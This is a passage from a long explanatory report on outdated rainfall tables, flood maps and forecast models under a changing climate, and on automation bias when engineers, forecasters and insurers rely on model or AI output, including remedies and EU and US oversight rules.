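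The software default takes the least effort to check, but it is also the easiest to miss because a filled-in field looks like a decision somebody has already made. An engineer who leaves an old edition in place has little excuse if the code requires the new one. At the other points, whoever asks the question usually takes on extra work or legal exposure.

### Tables from different decades

The current American tables, NOAA Atlas 14, came out one region at a time. The volume for Ohio, North Carolina and their neighbours dates from 2004. Later volumes covered California in 2011, much of the Midwest and the South in 2013, Texas in 2018, and Idaho, Montana and Wyoming in 2024. No volume covers Washington or Oregon. The coverage is uneven partly because the states and agencies that use the studies have mostly had to pay for them, as the Water Environment Federation's *A look at the U.S. National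 Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration* explains.

Every volume of Atlas 14 assumes a stable climate. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2024) pointed out that the atlas uses only historical data, while many projects have service lives of 50 to 100 years. Ohio's data end in 2000, according to WVXU's *What is a 1,000-year storm and why does it matter?* (2026), so a drain that Cincinnati builds in 2026 to last 50 years will reach the end of its life 76 years after the data end.

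Most Texas localities had used a federal rainfall atlas from 1961 for decades. In 2018 Atlas 14 raised the benchmark rainfalls west of San Antonio by 30% to 40%, according to KEDT's *Latest Precipitation Models Still Seem to Underestimate Risk* (2026). John Nielsen-Gammon, the state climatologist, said that a warming climate should raise such values, but that better measurements and modelling may explain part of the increase there. Some of the old figures may therefore have been too low even for the climate of 1961.

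Rain in July 2026 then set four-day records in the Texas towns of Uvalde and Sabinal. These ranked as 1,000-year events and came a year after another such event on the Guadalupe River. Matthew Berg, a scientist at a Houston risk firm, told KEDT that the new tables also seem too low. He may be right, but a count of 1,000-year storms is weak evidence for it. According to WVXU, such storms are defined for 19 durations, from five minutes to 60 days, and each place has its own odds. A large state will therefore have one somewhere much more often than once in 1,000 years.

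### How far the design values lag

Daniel Wright, Christopher Bosma and Tania Lopez-Cantu (2019) avoided this problem by counting storms above published design levels at many gauges across the United States. They found that storms above the 100-year level were about 85% more frequent in the eastern states in 2017 than in 1950. In 2023 the First Street Foundation, a non-profit group that models climate risk, found that 100-year rainfall had already become four times as likely in a fifth of the country, according to the Daily Herald's *NOAA was developing tool to help communities prepare for extreme rainfall*.

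Changes in the frequency of heavy rainfall sound larger than the corresponding changes in rainfall amount, which engineers need to size pipes. At the hypothetical site with a 100-year rainfall of 129 mm, a shift that makes that amount four times as likely raises the 100-year rainfall by only 16%, to 150 mm.

The most extreme storms around the Great Lakes drop 45% more rain than they did in the 1950s, and extreme rain in the Midwest could become another 20% to 30% heavier if the planet warms by 2°C, according to National Climate Assessment figures reported in Sommer's *Midwest is overwhelmed by rainfall caused by rising temps* (2026). In Florida, Broward County expects storms to bring 13% to 20% more rain by mid-century and is trying to enlarge its roads' drainage, pumps and storage to match (WLRN's *How much rain can Florida take?* (2026)).

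In a recent flood, more than 15 inches of rain fell on parts of the Palm Beach Gardens area in about 12 hours, and the city used Atlas 14 to rate 13 inches as a 100-year storm and 15 inches as close to a 200-year storm, according to WPTV's *More than 15 inches of rain reported*. Adding Broward's estimated increase of 13% to 20% to the 13 inches gives 14.7 to 15.6 inches. If that estimate also holds in neighbouring Palm Beach County, a 15-inch storm will be roughly the city's 100-year storm by mid-century.

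### When the standard sets the limit

Some streets would flood even if engineers used up-to-date rainfall tables. On 17 July 2026, 5.07 inches of rain fell in three hours on the east side of Cincinnati, above the 4.83 inches that Atlas 14 gives for a three-hour, 1,000-year storm. Hundreds of sewers backed up. The sewer district designs new works for a 10-year storm, so this storm would have overwhelmed them even if the table had been current.

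That standard is a decision about how much to spend. The district's director of capital planning, John Barton, told WVXU that earlier generations had filled in a creek and built houses over it, and that customers would not pay 12 times their current rates to undo this. WLRN reports that new roads in South Florida can often handle about 7 inches of rain a day and old ones 3 or 4. Officials there consider it absurdly expensive to build for 24 inches.

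Palm Beach Gardens said that its drains had performed as designed while parts of the city lay under a foot of water. The city could be right, because a council that accepts a 10-year standard accepts some flooding, and engineers who meet that standard are not trusting a number too much. But the council relied on the rainfall table when it chose the standard. If the table's 10-year storm now comes every six years, residents are getting, without anyone having voted for it, less protection than they agreed to pay for.

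### Waiting for Atlas 15

NOAA is preparing Atlas 15, a successor to Atlas 14 that drops the assumption of a stable climate. According to NOAA, the first volume will estimate present-day rainfall while allowing for trends in the observations, and will replace Atlas 14 on publication. The second will multiply those estimates by factors from climate models to project rainfall as far as 2100.

NOAA released a trial version of Atlas 15 for Montana in September 2024. In spring 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered a review of the second volume, and officials told the newspaper that work on it had stopped for months. The administration reversed course after the deadly Texas floods that July, according to ENR's *Work to Resume on NOAA's Atlas 15*. The Association of State Floodplain Managers' *After Brief Delay, NOAA's Atlas 15 Project Moves Ahead* described the interruption as a pause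 of about a month in contracts, and reported that NOAA was going ahead with both volumes. In a NOAA presentation, Smith (2025) had said that the full release would contain only the first.

NOAA has also postponed its preliminary figures for the lower 48 states, first from 2025 to early 2026 and then, in its May 2026 progress report, to September. A 60-day public review has to come before publication. NOAA has drafted questions for the reviewers, including which levels of warming, from 1.5°C to 5°C, they would use from the second volume (NOAA). In late 2026 cities still quoted Atlas 14 after a flood.

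Engineers design dams and nuclear plants using a more extreme figure, the probable maximum precipitation, which is roughly the most rain a storm could physically produce at a site. NOAA is revising this figure too, but Mahoney (2026), in *Project Updates*, expects the first complete sets of new simulations only in the first half of 2027. The infrastructure law that paid for the start of this work provided money only until September 2026.

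A single update also goes out of date. Jeremy Porter of First Street predicted that the first volume's estimates would become outdated "very quickly". According to a NOAA flyer distributed by the Bassett Creek Watershed Management Commission in Minnesota, a 2022 law provides for new estimates at least every 10 years, so the estimates could be replaced five times during a culvert's 50-year life.

### Australia's allowance

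Australia adds a climate allowance to its design rainfall. Its national flood guideline, *Australian Rainfall and Runoff*, revised this allowance in 2024. The engineer takes the historical value from the table and adjusts it:

adjusted rainfall = table value × (1 + α/100)^ΔT

ΔT is the warming in degrees since the period 1961–1990, and α is the percentage increase in rainfall for each degree. The guideline sets α at 15 for storms of up to an hour and 8 for storms of a day or longer, with values in between for other durations. With 2°C of warming, the design rainfall for the invented housing estate rises by 32%, from 90 to 119 mm an hour. The pipe then needs a diameter of 1,060 mm, so the engineer would order the next size above 1,050 mm.

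The allowance is uncertain. The scientific review behind it, by Conrad Wasko and colleagues (2024), gives a range of 7% to 28% per degree for short storms, or an increase of 14% to 64% at 2°C of warming. The engineer must also choose a value for ΔT, which depends on how long the pipe will last and on future greenhouse gas emissions.

The guideline mainly changes what an engineer has to justify. An American engineer who overrides an Atlas 14 value by adding 32% may have to defend that figure to a client and a reviewer. In Australia the allowance is normal procedure, so an engineer can cite the guideline and has to explain leaving the allowance out. Engineers may apply the 15% uncritically too, but they will at least start from a number that allows for warming.

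Some places in the United States have acted without waiting for the national rainfall table to be updated. Sommer reports that North Carolina began building roads for heavier future storms after Hurricane Helene, at a higher cost. This and Broward's plans show that agencies can depart from Atlas 14 when they want to and can find the money.

### Federal flood maps

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) draws the maps that define flood zones in the United States. Its engineers estimate the river flow that has a 1% chance of being reached or exceeded in any year, usually from past flows, then use a hydraulic model to work out how high the water would rise. They draw a line where that level meets the ground. A house inside the line needs flood insurance if it has a federally backed mortgage, and local rules often require its lowest floor to be above the mapped level.

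Many of the maps are old or incomplete. A 2017 audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that FEMA could vouch for the flood data on only 42% of the stream miles in its programme. Oliver Wing and colleagues (2018) simulated floods across the lower 48 states, including small streams that FEMA had not mapped, and estimated that 41 million people live where the yearly chance of flooding is at least 1%, compared with 13 million based on FEMA's maps. Most of this gap comes from missing streams and has little to do with warming, which would widen it. The maps also largely omit floods that occur when rain overwhelms drains.

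A lender who requires insurance only inside the line is applying the law. A family outside the line who assume they are safe come closer to an error of omission, because they treat the lack of a warning as evidence of safety. But such families seldom have contrary information, so most of these cases would fail the second part of the test.

After FEMA issued preliminary flood maps for New York City in 2015, the city hired experts and appealed, arguing that FEMA had overstated the flood levels. In 2016 FEMA agreed to redraw the maps. In the meantime, insurance still depended on the 2007 maps, and the building code applied whichever of the two was stricter. Such an appeal is far beyond the budget of an engineer designing one house. The city was asking for a smaller flood zone. As with wildfire scores, owners have little reason to appeal when a map shows too little risk.

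### Rival models of the same street

Private flood models fill many of the gaps in FEMA's maps and give a risk figure for each property, but they can disagree badly about which properties will flood. Jochen Schubert, Katharine Mach and Brett Sanders (2024) compared First Street's national model with their own model of Los Angeles, which represents drains and small changes in ground level in more detail. For individual cities, the two models' estimates of the people and property exposed differed by a factor of 4 to 18. Across the county, there was only about a one in four chance that the models agreed on which properties were at risk.

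The detailed model may be wrong. Los Angeles has not had a 100-year flood in recent times to test it against, and the researchers were judging a rival's product against their own. But a model without drains will predict flooding in the wrong streets however the climate changes, so their general criticism of national models in cities is convincing.

Insurers can tolerate some of this disagreement because errors on single houses partly cancel out over a large portfolio, but an engineer setting the floor level of a clinic relies on the estimate for one site. Looking up a second model takes little effort and would often reveal the disagreement, although the engineer would still not know which answer to believe.

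### Designers who receive advice from AI

Few experiments have tested how engineers respond to computed advice. The most relevant one is reported in *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams* (2021). Guanglu Zhang, Ayush Raina, Jonathan Cagan and Christopher McComb asked teams to design a truss, the kind of framework that holds up many bridges. Some teams received suggestions from a deep-learning system trained on earlier designers' work. Partway through, the researchers abruptly changed the problem.

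The AI improved early results only for the weaker teams. It made the stronger teams worse both before and after the problem changed, so the change can't explain all of the harm. A strong team may lose time considering suggestions that are worse than its own ideas, or it may give up a good approach to follow a mediocre one, though only the second resembles automation bias.

The experiment tested a sudden change, whereas rainfall tables go out of date gradually. It is a fair guide to how a team might use AI when a client changes the brief, but weaker evidence about whether engineers would notice a slow change in baseline rainfall.

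In a related experiment by Leah Chong and colleagues (2022), people solved chess problems with suggestions from an AI. Their confidence in themselves, more than their confidence in the AI, determined whether they accepted its suggestions, and they often blamed themselves for its mistakes. That self-blame could lead them to rely even more on an AI that was performing badly. A junior engineer who sees an odd result in a drainage model might similarly assume their own inputs are wrong and keep adjusting them until the result looks normal. The chess players had no client or reviewer, so this would need to be tested in design offices.

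AI is also being applied to sewer pipe inspection. Joakim Haurum and Thomas Moeslund (2021) assembled *Sewer-ML*, a set of 1.3 million images from sewer inspections, and tested image-recognition systems on it. The best system scored about 91% at recognising pipes without defects, but only 55% on a measure that gives more weight to the costliest defects. The two scores use different formulas, so they are only roughly comparable. An inspector who reviews only the images that the software flags would not see the defects it misses. The study tested the software alone, so it does not measure how often inspectors would catch those defects.

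The scores cover damage that a camera can see, so an undamaged pipe that is too small for today's storms would pass. An asset manager who ranks pipes for replacement by condition could leave it in place for decades.

### The Sleipner A platform

The best-known failure from unchecked structural software is the sinking of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, which was unrelated to climate. The platform was designed to stand on a cluster of hollow concrete cells on the bed of the North Sea. On 23 August 1991, engineers were lowering the concrete base into a fjord near Stavanger for a test when a cell wall cracked and water poured in faster than the pumps could remove it. The base sank and broke apart on the bottom. Nobody died, but the loss was about $700 million.

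The designers had calculated the forces with finite element software, which divides a structure into small blocks and solves the equations for each. Their blocks were too large and badly shaped where three cells met. Investigators found that the analysis had underestimated the shear forces there by 47%, so the walls were too thin and some of the steel reinforcement was too short. A finer analysis after the accident predicted that the wall would fail at a depth of 62 metres, close to the 65 metres at which it had failed.

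The program's calculations were correct, but the description of the structure it was given was wrong. The output was wrong, the engineers were free to reject it, and they built from it, so the case clearly meets three parts of the test. The second part, that contrary information was available, is doubtful, because a calculation would have produced that information but apparently nobody had done it. Complacency describes this better than automation bias in the strict sense.

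The design error in Sleipner A came to light before anyone lived on the platform, but one in a culvert may go unnoticed for decades until a heavy storm tests it. Better software practice could also have caught the Sleipner error, because the calculation had a definite correct answer. Using a finer mesh in a drainage model does not correct the rainfall figures entered into it.

### What the profession expects

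Courts generally judge engineers by the standard of care, which is the skill and care that competent members of the profession ordinarily use in similar circumstances. The standard does not require engineers to be right. An engineer who sizes a culvert from the table in the code, as every colleague in the county does, will usually have met it even if the culvert floods. Using a different figure can be legally riskier, because the engineer then has to show that it was reasonable.

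This is a reason to use the number even without trusting it, but the third part of the test, the freedom to depart from the output, must be applied carefully here because drainage codes commonly set a minimum. The law may allow an engineer to propose a bigger pipe, but the engineer may be unable to make the client buy it. An engineer who raises the problem in writing and then builds the client's smaller pipe has not shown automation bias. An engineer who never checks the date of the data may have shown it, if better local figures were easy to find and the client would have paid for them.

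Following common practice is not always a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held two tugs unfit for sea because they lacked working radios that could have received storm warnings, although most tugs had none. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade may lag in adopting new and available devices. Courts usually give more weight to custom when judging professionals than tug owners, so the case is a warning to engineers rather than a binding rule. The case becomes more relevant as climate-adjusted rainfall estimates get easier to obtain.

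For now, no single party takes full responsibility for the design rainfall estimate. NOAA leaves users and other agencies to decide how far its estimates apply to their work, while engineers follow local codes that rely on NOAA's judgment. When the first volume of Atlas 15 becomes the national standard, engineers will customarily begin to favour its estimates, and leaving Atlas 14 in the software will be harder to justify. Cities whose codes name Atlas 14 will have to amend them first.

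## Ways to keep people checking the output

Better checking helps only people who are free to act on what they find. El Dorado's managers were not, because their licence tied them to one forecast, but many forecasters, underwriters and engineers have at least some freedom. Psychologists have tried several ways to make people check an output more carefully, mostly in trials with pilots, doctors, students or online volunteers. The exception is stating the output's uncertainty, which hydrologists have tested in games about floods and reservoirs.

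### Judging before seeing the output

A forecaster who writes down an estimate before opening the model's output starts from their own number instead of the model's. The written estimate also shows later whether the output changed the forecaster's mind.

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. People seem to become attached to an answer they have recorded, which protects them from bad advice but makes them reject good advice too.

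The 2026 experiment with West Point cadets fits this pattern, because everyone answered first and then rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. No group saw the advice first, so the experiment can't show how much the order mattered.

*Stuck on Suggestions* cites research in which people moved, on average, only about 30% of the way towards outside advice. The pathologists in the paper's own study moved further, perhaps because they had made their own estimates two weeks earlier and were influenced more by the number on the screen.

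A commercial underwriter can make a first guess in a few minutes, but an independent forecast of seasonal runoff could take days. The forecast is also less useful as a check if the forecaster's experience comes from the same years as the model's baseline.

### Stating the uncertainty

When a forecast includes a probability, people can see how likely it is to be wrong and decide whether a precaution is worth its cost. In an experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), participants decided whether to salt a town's roads, and lost money from a virtual budget if they didn't salt and the roads froze. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* reports that participants who saw the probability of frost decided more accurately, and trusted the forecast more, than those who saw only the expected overnight low.

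*The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* raises the concern that a low stated probability could discourage people from acting when they should, for example before a hurricane, and describes three more road-salting experiments designed to test this. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, also gave participants advice from a decision aid. People followed the aid less when it had raised more false alarms, but adding a probability made them more willing to follow it and improved their decisions.

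Ramos, van Andel and Pappenberger (2013), in *Do probabilistic forecasts lead to better decisions?*, ran a similar test with 98 people at a session on flood forecasting. The players controlled a gate that could divert a river away from a town. Opening it cost 2,000 tokens in compensation to farmers, and a flood in the town cost 7,000. The river flooded above 3.9 metres. In the first game, players saw the forecast level, its error band and the probability of a flood. In the second they faced the same six cases in a different order, four of them with the forecast level alone:

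| Forecast level (metres) | Probability of a flood | Opened the gate, with the probability shown | Opened the gate, with only the level shown | Did it flood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.81 ± 0.07 | 10% | 6% | 83% | No |
| 3.71 ± 0.16 | 13% | 7% | 62% | No |
| 3.58 ± 0.37 | 20% | 24% | 12% | Yes |
| 3.52 ± 0.51 | 24% | 44% | 10% | No |

Given these costs, opening the gate is worthwhile on average only when the chance of a flood is above about 29%. When players could see the probabilities, most kept the gate shut in all four cases, which was the right choice by this rule. When they couldn't, they judged by how close the forecast came to 3.9 metres, and most opened the gate for the least likely flood and left it shut for the most likely one.

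Of the 98 players, 72 finished the second game with less money than the first, and 14 with more. The average difference was 3,000 tokens, a tenth of the starting budget. Some of the difference may have come from the order of events, because the second game began with a flood while most players had the gate shut, which probably made them more cautious. The players had no source of information besides the forecast, so the game shows how well people use a forecast, but not whether they would notice a wrong one.

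Arnal, Ramos and colleagues (2016), in *Willingness-to-pay for a probabilistic flood forecast*, came closer to answering that question by secretly giving some players biased forecasts. Each player had a river and, in five successive cases, could buy protection for 2,000 tokens or risk damage of 4,000. At those prices, protection is worth buying when a flood is more likely than not, so the forecast's median was a good guide if it was unbiased. Players with unbiased forecasts finished the first round with more money on average than players with biased ones.

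Some of the others apparently noticed the bias. On one river the only flood came at the end of the round, and the forecasts that were too low missed it. Only about a quarter of the players with those forecasts did not buy protection. The group was small, and some may have been cautious anyway. They had also seen several outcomes in a few minutes, which is much faster feedback than people get with a seasonal forecast.

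The players then bid for a second set of forecasts without knowing its quality. Nine of them offered at least 10,000 tokens, enough to buy protection in every remaining case, and eight of the nine had received biased forecasts in the first round. Arnal and colleagues concluded that these players had misunderstood the game. *Understanding the value of a forecast using an online game* also cites evidence that people form more extreme beliefs from information they have bought than from free information, which could matter to an insurer that pays for a catastrophe model.

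Giving people a range of possible outcomes does not make a decision easy. In *An experiment on risk-based decision-making in water management using monthly probabilistic forecasts* (2016), Crochemore, Ramos and colleagues had players set a reservoir's monthly releases from probability forecasts of inflow. Only 20% got through the season without overfilling the reservoir or breaking the limits on releases downstream. The successful players tended to look several months ahead and empty the reservoir gradually before the peak inflow. All the players had probabilities, so the game does not measure how much these helped.

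In *How Does Seasonal Forecast Performance Influence Decision-Making?*, Crochemore, Cantone and colleagues varied the quality of the forecasts in another reservoir game, with 367 participants, mostly researchers, forecasters and consultants. They distinguished a forecast's sharpness (how narrow its range is) from its reliability (how well its stated probabilities match what happens). Players needed about 60% reliability to base decisions on the forecast. To take risks successfully, they needed more than 70% reliability and a sharp forecast. Better forecasts allowed them to give up purely cautious strategies.

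### When the range comes from the old climate

A changing climate can make a forecast less reliable without widening its range, if that range is calculated from the model's past errors.

A small forecast error can mislead a careful user, as the first case in the flood game shows. The forecast was 3.81 metres, and the stated 10% chance of a flood roughly fits a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 7 cm. If the model forecasts 6 cm too low because the soil is wetter than in its baseline, the true median is 3.87 metres and the chance of passing 3.9 metres is about 33%, enough to justify opening the gate. The screen would still show 10%, and the 94% of players who sensibly kept the gate shut would have made the wrong decision. Probabilities made these players better at following the forecast, so they would also have followed it when it was wrong.

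Forecasters can also report how confident they are in the model. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* tested this by showing people a range of possible temperatures and the forecaster's confidence, rated low, medium or high. People became more cautious when the range was wide, and also when the confidence was low. California's forecasters could have attached a low rating to their March 2021 median after CNRFC warned about dry soil. Adding a rating takes almost no effort, but someone has to notice the problem first. If forecasters attach a low rating every year to protect themselves, users will learn to ignore it.

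### Explanations

An explanation should let people see when the model has reached its answer for a bad reason, but trials give mixed results. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. An explanation can evidently persuade people without helping them check. They then accept more wrong recommendations, and they reject fewer correct ones only because they accept more of everything.

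Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had better results with explanations in a maze-solving task. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to verify. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people engage with the AI's advice, for instance by having them decide first or wait for its answer. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the ones that worked best. An agency that chooses software by staff preference could therefore reject the more effective version.

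Explanations usually describe what a model used. A chart that attributes 70% of a runoff forecast to the snowpack and 30% to recent rain looks complete even if the model left out soil moisture. A more useful explanation would show the forecaster the most similar years in the record, or show that no past year combined this much snow with soil this dry. A forecaster could check that claim in a few minutes, much as the participants could check a path through a maze. Researchers would still need to test whether such explanations improve forecasts.

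### Practice with failures

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated process plant with software that diagnosed faults. Some students saw wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that the software could fail. The first group checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but still did not check everything they needed to. The method takes some training time and requires realistic examples.

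Telling people about the bias has worked less well. In Skitka's experiment with student pairs, training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Mosier and colleagues (2001) tested the idea with professional aircrews and found that neither the training nor on-screen prompts to verify the automation had an effect.

A more recent trial suggests that general training in AI is not enough either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Their diagnostic accuracy was about 73%, compared with 85% for those who received error-free advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show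 whether the training reduced automation bias, but substantial bias clearly remained.

A water agency could have new forecasters practise on past seasons, including 2021, and hide each outcome until they had committed to a figure. If the model had failed in most of those seasons, the forecasters could learn to distrust a sound model, as people in Dietvorst's experiments did after they saw a model err. The agency can replay only the failures it has already had, so someone who has practised with dry soil may still miss an early snowmelt.

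### Answering for accuracy

People who expect to have to explain a decision have a reason to look at the evidence before making it. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some students in a flight simulation that they would have to justify their results. Students accountable for accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of both omission and commission.

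The result with professional pilots was weaker. In an earlier study by Mosier and colleagues (1998), telling pilots they were accountable made no clear difference, perhaps because pilots already feel responsible for a flight. Pilots who reported a stronger sense of accountability did check the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people.

Accountability strengthens the bias if people have to justify only their overrides. A fairer rule would also require reasons for a sample of accepted outputs, although writing them takes staff time.

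Accuracy is a poor standard for judging people when nobody can observe it soon enough, as with the sizing of a storm drain. Even for a yearly forecast, punishing a forecaster for one bad year may only encourage wider ranges or safer-looking methods. For rare events, it makes more sense to hold people accountable for what they checked, such as the year a rainfall table's data ends.

### A second reviewer

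A second person can catch an error the first one missed, but only by checking separately. Skitka's student pairs did no better than individuals, and Mosier and colleagues found in 2001 that the bias persisted in professional aircrews, whose members watched the same automated displays. The trials provide little evidence on reviewers who make their own estimate before seeing the first person's work.

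The benefit also depends on whether the two people tend to miss the same errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two engineers misses 40% of the errors in a design. If their misses are unrelated, the pair misses 16%. But suppose 30% of all errors are invisible to both engineers because they trained on the same rainfall record. Each engineer still misses 40% in total, but the pair misses 31%. Paying for a second engineer then adds much less protection, and a changing climate makes such shared misses more common.

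A reviewer can also reject good work. If two engineers each wrongly reject 10% of sound designs, their mistakes are unrelated, and either can send a design back, they will send back about 19% of sound designs. Requiring both to agree before rejecting a design would reduce that figure but let more bad designs through. A reviewer from another field, such as a climate scientist or a hydrologist from a drier region, is more likely to make different mistakes, but will cost more and may be wrong about local conditions.

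### What European law asks

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to disregard or override its output, and its provider must enable them to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act names no other cognitive bias, although the people overseeing a system may also be prone to algorithm aversion.

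The duty would apply to few decisions about water, premiums and pipes. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance but not property insurance, so a flood or wildfire score for a house is not high-risk under that heading. For water, the list covers AI used as a safety component in managing and operating the supply. The Act's preamble gives the example of monitoring water pressure. The list probably would not cover a seasonal forecast that only helps divide water between farms and cities, or software for sizing storm drains. A system that warns dam operators of dangerous inflows is harder to classify. The Act does not cover printed rainfall tables, and it may not cover simple statistical equations either.

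These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses.

Providers can also decide for themselves that some of their systems are exempt. One exemption covers AI that is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a person may still rely too much on such a system, and that it is unclear how anyone could prove the AI had no influence. The pathologists' shift towards wrong predictions supports their objection.

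### Whether a duty to be aware can work

Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that authorities can enforce the awareness duty as written. Article 14 places it on the provider, who designs the screen and writes the instructions. But the bias also comes from workload, training and working conditions, which the organisation using the system controls. Another article requires that organisation to assign competent, trained and properly supported people. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this could plausibly include a duty to make staff aware of the bias, but no such duty is explicit in the text.

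A provider might also think that printing a warning fulfils the duty. Laux and Ruschemeier disagree because the Act requires effective oversight, and the aircrew trial gives a practical reason to agree with them. But a provider that fears being blamed for overreliance could design its system to encourage users to reject its advice. Rejecting good advice would then harm the organisation using the system and the people affected by its decisions.

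Proving a violation would be difficult. One bad decision rarely shows that a person was biased, and recreating the working conditions in an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might examine the system's records for signs of bias, such as approvals made too quickly for anyone to have read the evidence. A court would also need to know what the correct decision was, which may be impossible for an estimate such as the loss from a 1-in-200-year storm.

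Researchers have suggested that the technical standards under the Act should refer to current research on automation bias, perhaps through a checklist of causes and remedies. Testing each oversight arrangement by experiment would be better, but they expect little willingness to pay for it. A checklist would need care, because several remedies that make people less likely to accept bad advice also make them reject good advice.

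Other European rules may apply to property insurers sooner. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss the *SCHUFA* judgment from the EU's highest court. Under that judgment, an automated score can itself count as an automated decision under data protection law if it decisively determines a later decision, even one that a person formally makes. The case concerned credit, but the same reasoning could apply to an underwriter who refuses to cover a homeowner because of a flood score. EIOPA's August 2025 opinion on how insurers should govern AI outside the high-risk list includes human oversight.

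### What American insurance regulators ask

US states handle most insurance regulation. In December 2023 their joint body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, and about half the states had issued a version of it by 2025. It applies to property insurance as well as to life and health. In July 2024 New York published its own guidance on AI and outside consumer data in underwriting and pricing, which deals mainly with unfair discrimination.

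Under the bulletin, each insurer should have a written programme for governing and testing its AI systems, including those it buys from vendors. Controls should be stricter where consumers could suffer more harm, and the insurer should consider how far people take part in the final decision. Regulators can ask for the records during an investigation, and inspecting them is easier than proving what an underwriter knew. But checks that focus on harm to consumers, like California's wildfire appeals, will mostly catch houses that a model rates as too risky.

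The bulletin also asks insurers to look for model drift, which it defines as a loss of performance when conditions no longer match the training data. That definition covers a wildfire score trained on data from cooler decades. An insurer can meet this expectation by regularly testing the score against new claims, even if its underwriters never question the score for an individual house.

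## Monitoring models and planning for more than one climate

Users can tell that a model is getting worse only if they keep its old forecasts and compare them with what happened. California's auditor recommended that the state do this every year for its runoff forecasts. But a few years of comparisons seldom settle whether a model has failed, and a dam or levee may last longer than any useful test of the model used to plan it. Planners can also look for designs that would work in several climates.

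### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

For each season, a runoff agency should record the median forecast, the range, the actual runoff and the direction of the error. After a large error, staff can rerun the model with the weather that followed. If most of the error disappears, the weather caused it; otherwise, the cause is the model or the measurements that staff entered. The California audit did not separate these causes for 2021.

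The agency also needs to decide in advance what will trigger a review or a refit, because otherwise staff can find an excuse for each miss. Suppose the trigger is three or more misses in five years. If an 80% range is sound and the years are independent, the probability of this is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

A sound range will therefore set off the alarm in 5.8% of five-year periods. Over six such periods in a row, the chance of at least one false alarm is 30%. The same rule is also poor at catching a bad range:

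| Trigger | Chance of a false alarm if the range still contains 80% of outcomes | Chance of an alarm if it now contains only 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more misses in 5 years | 5.8% | 50% |
| 5 or more misses in 10 years | 3.3% | 62% |
| 8 or more misses in 20 years | 3.2% | 87% |

Twenty years is a long time to wait, and in simulations of California's reservoirs, a decline in supply often could not be detected until around the middle of the century. Three misses in five years justify an investigation, but they are weak grounds for refitting the model automatically. A hasty refit can also make the model worse by fitting it too closely to one unusual drought.

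### Getting more out of a short record

The direction of the misses is also evidence. Runoff should fall below a sound 80% range in only 10% of years, and the chance of this happening in three or more years out of five is 0.9%. Three forecasts that were all too high are therefore much stronger evidence that the range is wrong than three misses in mixed directions.

Monitoring more sites also helps, but not in proportion to their number. Ten rivers provide 50 outcomes in five years. If these were independent, a trigger of 16 misses would give a false alarm 3.1% of the time and would almost certainly catch a range whose coverage had fallen to 50%. But one drought can cause misses on all ten rivers. If the misses on any two rivers have a correlation of 0.5, the 50 outcomes contain about as much information on the miss rate as nine independent ones.

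Checking a model's misses against a physical indicator, such as soil moisture, can reveal a fault that doesn't show in the overall record. Suppose a model's 80% range has missed nine times in 30 years. A sound model would have at least that many misses about 13% of the time. But if four of the misses came in the five years with the driest soil, the model has a problem in dry years, because a sound model would miss four or more of those five years only 0.7% of the time. The agency must choose the indicator before it looks at the results. If staff try 20 unrelated indicators, the chance that at least one gives a result this unlikely is about 13%, even when the model is sound.

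A rival model's forecast can give reason to doubt an agency's own before the outcome is known, as the federal forecasters' lower figures did in March 2021. The gap does not show which forecast is wrong, but an agency could decide in advance that whenever a rival model's median falls outside the agency's range, staff must explain the difference in writing or publish a wider range.

### One small reservoir, three planning methods

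Take an invented reservoir that holds 6 million cubic metres and supplies a town with 10 million a year. It starts a three-year drought full, and the yearly inflow averages q million cubic metres. Ignoring evaporation, storage falls by 3 × (10 − q), so the reservoir runs dry if q is below 8. In the worst three-year drought on record, q was 8.4, and 1.2 million cubic metres remained at the end. The town has four options:

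| Plan | Runs dry if inflow averages less than | Decline from the worst recorded drought that would cause failure | Futures survived, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 8.0 | 5% | 40 |
| Cut demand by 5% | 7.5 | 11% | 50 |
| Raise the dam to hold 3 million more | 7.0 | 17% | 60 |
| Do both | 6.5 | 23% | 70 |

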